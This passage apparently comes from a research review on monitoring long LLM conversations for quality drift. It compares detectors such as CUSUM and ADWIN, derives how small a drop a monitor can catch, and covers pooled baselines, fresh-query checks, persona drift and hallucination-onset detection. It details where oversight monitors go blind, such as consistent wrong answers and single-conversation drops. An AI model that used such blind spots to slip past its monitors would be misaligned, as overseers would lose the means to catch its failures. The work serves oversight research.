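Accuracy collapsed even in dialogues that stayed easy throughout, so harder questions don't explain the drop. After turn 20 of these dialogues, accuracy was 10% to 14% with the full transcript and 82% to 86% with the summary. But the summary shortens the context, removes the model's earlier replies and corrects its mistakes all at once, so we can't tell from this comparison which change matters most.

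In a smaller experiment, Şenol revealed 48 math problems piece by piece, over four to nine turns, and either kept the model's earlier replies in the context or left them out. Keeping the replies lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 90% to 69% and Mistral-7B's from 35% to 6%. Llama-4 Scout's rate fell from 96% to 85%, but that drop could be due to chance.

### Why five detectors failed

A monitor in real use rarely has the right answers to check against, so Şenol also tracked three signs of quality that don't require them. Consistency is how often repeated answers to the same question agree, coherence is the absence of contradictions between reasoning steps, and stability is how similarly the repeated replies are worded. For GPT-4o-mini, accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last 20. Over the same period, consistency fell only from 0.79 to 0.64 and coherence from 0.54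 to 0.47, while stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

The likely reason is that a model with a wrong crate count in its transcript can reason from that count without contradicting itself and reach the same wrong answer each time. A monitor that looks for falling quality would miss this, and one that reacts to rising stability would detect a change but couldn't show whether it was for the worse.

Şenol fed these measures and accuracy itself to five detectors: CUSUM, Page–Hinkley, a weighted average, ADWIN, and DDM, which is designed to detect a rising error rate. The thresholds were meant to allow alarms in at most 5% of dialogues whose difficulty never changed. The detectors had 33 turns to detect scheduled changes in difficulty in other dialogues.

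With full transcripts, this calibration failed because accuracy also collapsed in the dialogues meant to represent normal behavior. In most configurations, no threshold on accuracy met the 5% limit. The other measures detected at most 11% of the scheduled changes. Accuracy had collapsed by turn 20, but the main monitor couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40 because it needed 20 turns to fill its window and then ignored the first 20 window averages.

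The correct summaries removed the collapse and left only the scheduled changes, but detection was still poor. Şenol developed detection rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to the other two models. CUSUM on accuracy detected 6 of 18 changes in the first model and 1 of 18 in the second. A rule based on coherence detected 11 and 16, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues without a change.

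ADWIN never raised an alarm, because the code omitted the variance term from its bound. Şenol corrected the error and reran the affected analyses, and none of the conclusions changed.

### The smallest drop a conversation can reveal

Part of the difficulty is a lack of data, which Şenol expresses as a formula. Suppose a monitor averages mW right-or-wrong results, one for each of the last W turns of m conversations that are all at the same turn number. Accuracy is p₀ before a change and p₁ = p₀ − δ after it. A single result has a standard deviation of σ₀ = √(p₀(1 − p₀)) before the change and σ₁ = √(p₁(1 − p₁)) after it.

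1. If nothing has changed, the average varies around p₀ with a standard deviation of σ₀/√(mW). For a 5% chance of a false alarm, the threshold has to be 1.645 of these standard deviations below p₀.
2. After the drop, the average varies around p₁ with a standard deviation of σ₁/√(mW). For an 80% chance of detection, p₁ has to be another 0.84 of these standard deviations below the threshold.
3. The drop has to cover both distances, so

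δ ≥ (1.645σ₀ + 0.84σ₁)/√(mW).

The table applies this to a window of 20 turns and a starting accuracy of 80%. It also shows the limit when the monitor tests after each of 67 turns and divides the 5% among those tests. The last column gives the drop that Şenol's detectors needed in simulations to reach 80% detection within 33 turns.

| Conversations pooled | One test | 67 tests | Simulated detectors |
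|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 points | 38 points | About 50 points |
| 6 | 10 points | 15 points | About 20 points |
| 18 | 5 points | 9 points | About 10 points |

The scheduled changes lowered accuracy by 10 to 30 points, so a detector watching one conversation had little chance of catching them. The real limits are higher than the formula gives, because it assumes independent turns and one early mistake often causes later ones. Changes in rare flags are much harder to detect. By the same formula, a single test needs about 800 turns, or 40 conversations with a 20-turn window each, to detect a rise from 1% to 2% of turns.

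The initial collapse, however, was about 50 points, large enough to show up in one conversation. In that case the monitor lacked a baseline from before the decline, and in real use it would also have lacked the right answers.

### Taking the baseline from other conversations

Pooling conversations helps when the same thing goes wrong in many of them. Suppose an update makes an agent forget its instructions after about 30 turns. The overseer can compare turns 30 to 50 of this week's conversations with the same turns from before the update. Matching by turn number accounts for any decline that is normal in long conversations.

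When Şenol pooled accuracy over six dialogues with correct summaries, CUSUM detected all three kinds of scheduled change in both models used for validation. It also gave a false alarm in one of the four pooled groups without a change. Four groups are far too few to establish a 5% false-alarm rate.

Pooling conversations can't protect a user whose conversation is the only one to go wrong, because a 50-point fall in one of 18 conversations lowers the pooled average by less than 3 points.

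An overseer can instead judge each conversation separately against a baseline built from earlier ones. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents whose steps a second model scores. It uses a few hundred earlier runs with known results to estimate how many times more likely a sequence of scores is in failed runs than in successful ones. It then finds the highest ratio each successful run reached and sets an alarm threshold that few successful runs would ever exceed. The limit on false alarms therefore covers a whole run, however long it lasts. With the paper's settings, a 5% limit requires at least about 115 successful runs.

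The method had modest power. On one set of questions, with a limit of 40%, it flagged 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. Few overseers could accept that many false alarms, though they may be tolerable if an alarm only makes the agent try again.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, used CUSUM with a baseline of healthy runs and found that detection depends on how long a run continues after the fault. In 771 failed runs collected by others, the monitor caught 51% of the failures with at least nine steps left after the fault and none with three or fewer. 61% of the failures were in the latter group. The baseline also had to come from the model being monitored. When Dubey applied one model's baseline to another, 75% of healthy runs set off alarms.

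A monitor can detect some faults without a baseline. Dubey wrote fixed checks that recompute an agent's total from the tool results it received and confirm that it made every required call. These checks caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms. Such checks work only where the overseer can state in advance what a correct run must contain.

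### Asking again without the history

An overseer can also check a single conversation by putting the latest question to the same model without its earlier replies, then comparing the two answers. The new query might contain all the user's messages or a stored record of the current state. Because both answers are to the same question, its difficulty doesn't distort the comparison, and the overseer doesn't need earlier turns as a baseline.

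Şenol's results suggest that comparing the model's answers from a summary and from the transcript could work well for detecting the collapse. In the easy dialogues, the model was right at least 82% of the time with the correct summary and at most 14% with the transcript, so the two answers must have differed on at least 68% of turns. But Şenol didn't test this comparison as an alarm, and a summary written by the model could repeat its mistakes. The closest test, on the math problems, compared whether the model was ready to answer with and without its earlier replies. This predicted whether the model would still be waiting for information at the end with an AUC of at most 0.67, and it mostly showed that the model had already fallen behind.

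A fresh query is better when one conversation matters and the user's messages or stored records determine the right answer. It takes at least one extra call per check, though the overseer could check only every tenth turn. It works less well if the earlier replies contain something the user has since accepted, such as a plan, because the two answers may differ for good reasons. Pooling is better for a fault that affects many conversations slightly.

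In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a related comparison to study changes in a model's manner. They copy a real coding session at some point, ask the copy an unrelated question, such as its favorite programming language, and discard it. They also ask the same model the question after meaningless filler of the same length. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 3 on how closely it keeps to the usual style of an AI assistant. In one session of 9,643 agent steps, the real history shifted the average score by at least 0.30 for 17 of 23 models.

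Across 57 sessions, the shift was present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards, so a baseline taken from the session's own early steps would have hidden it. Its size is uncertain because five judges' averages differed even in sign. In tests added in September 2026, the shift was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6.

An overseer with access to the weights can also compare replies with a reference fixed in advance. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) computes a direction in a model's internal states that separates its default manner from role-playing, then measures each reply along it. In three open-weight models, coding kept the replies near the default, while emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature moved them away.

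Drift sometimes starts later in a conversation. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) covers 449 sessions with a voice assistant for older adults. In five of six session types, drift was rare at the start and most common later. But the sessions averaged fewer than ten assistant turns, so a monitor would have few turns from which to build a baseline.

### Detecting the first false token

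A single answer contains far more tokens than most conversations have turns. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) treats the first token of an unsupported statement as a change point. He uses 2,700 test answers from RAGTruth, where people marked such statements. A small neural network uses 33 features of each token to estimate the odds that the token belongs to an unsupported statement. CUSUM then sums the logarithms of these odds, less a constant, instead of exact likelihood ratios.

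Itkin set the average run length to 100 tokens. The features seemed to provide about 3.5 units of evidence per token, so the classical limit on delay is ln(100)/3.5, or 1.3 tokens. The learned CUSUM caught only 24% of cases, with an average delay of 11.5 tokens in those cases. A threshold applied directly to the network's output caught 30%, with an average delay of 13.4 tokens. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the answer, the detectors' average delays were 56 to 66 tokens.

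Even with these results, an overseer should expect about one false alarm per clean answer, because the answers average a little over 120 tokens. Unsupported statements last about 11 tokens on average, and many would therefore end before the alarm.

Most of the gap to the limit comes from the score, which captures only 0.78 units of evidence per token. Neither adding features based on repeated answers nor using a different training objective improved the score.

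### Newer models and longer runs

The models in these experiments are mostly small or old. RAGTruth includes answers from Llama-2-7B-chat, and *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) still tests detection of false passages on models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. More recent work on individual tokens doesn't always measure delay; *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, reports precision and recall instead.

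Şenol's dialogues may also exaggerate how fast current models decline. Şenol couldn't include Gemma 4 31B because even the hardest calibration questions were too easy for it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that mistakes in a transcript make further mistakes more likely, including in larger models. Models that reason before answering largely avoided this problem, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps of a simple task in a single turn. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), spreading a task over several turns lowered accuracy by an average of 36 points across eight models, but GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 stayed at 85% or higher in every multi-turn coding test.

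Better models make mistakes later or less often, but their mistakes remain hard to find. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes 2,620 agent runs, many by frontier models, in which people marked the first mistake. Current models could not reliably locate it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that faults entered early. In most cases, the transcript already contained information that could have stopped the failure, but no agent used it.

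An agent's own confidence is a poor early warning of failure. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked five open-weight models to state their confidence at every step of long web searches. Confidence predicted failure with an AUC of only 0.60 halfway through a run, but 0.85 at the final step. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so doubts about an early attempt revealed little about the final answer. In these experiments, restarting runs that ended with low confidence worked better than intervening partway through.
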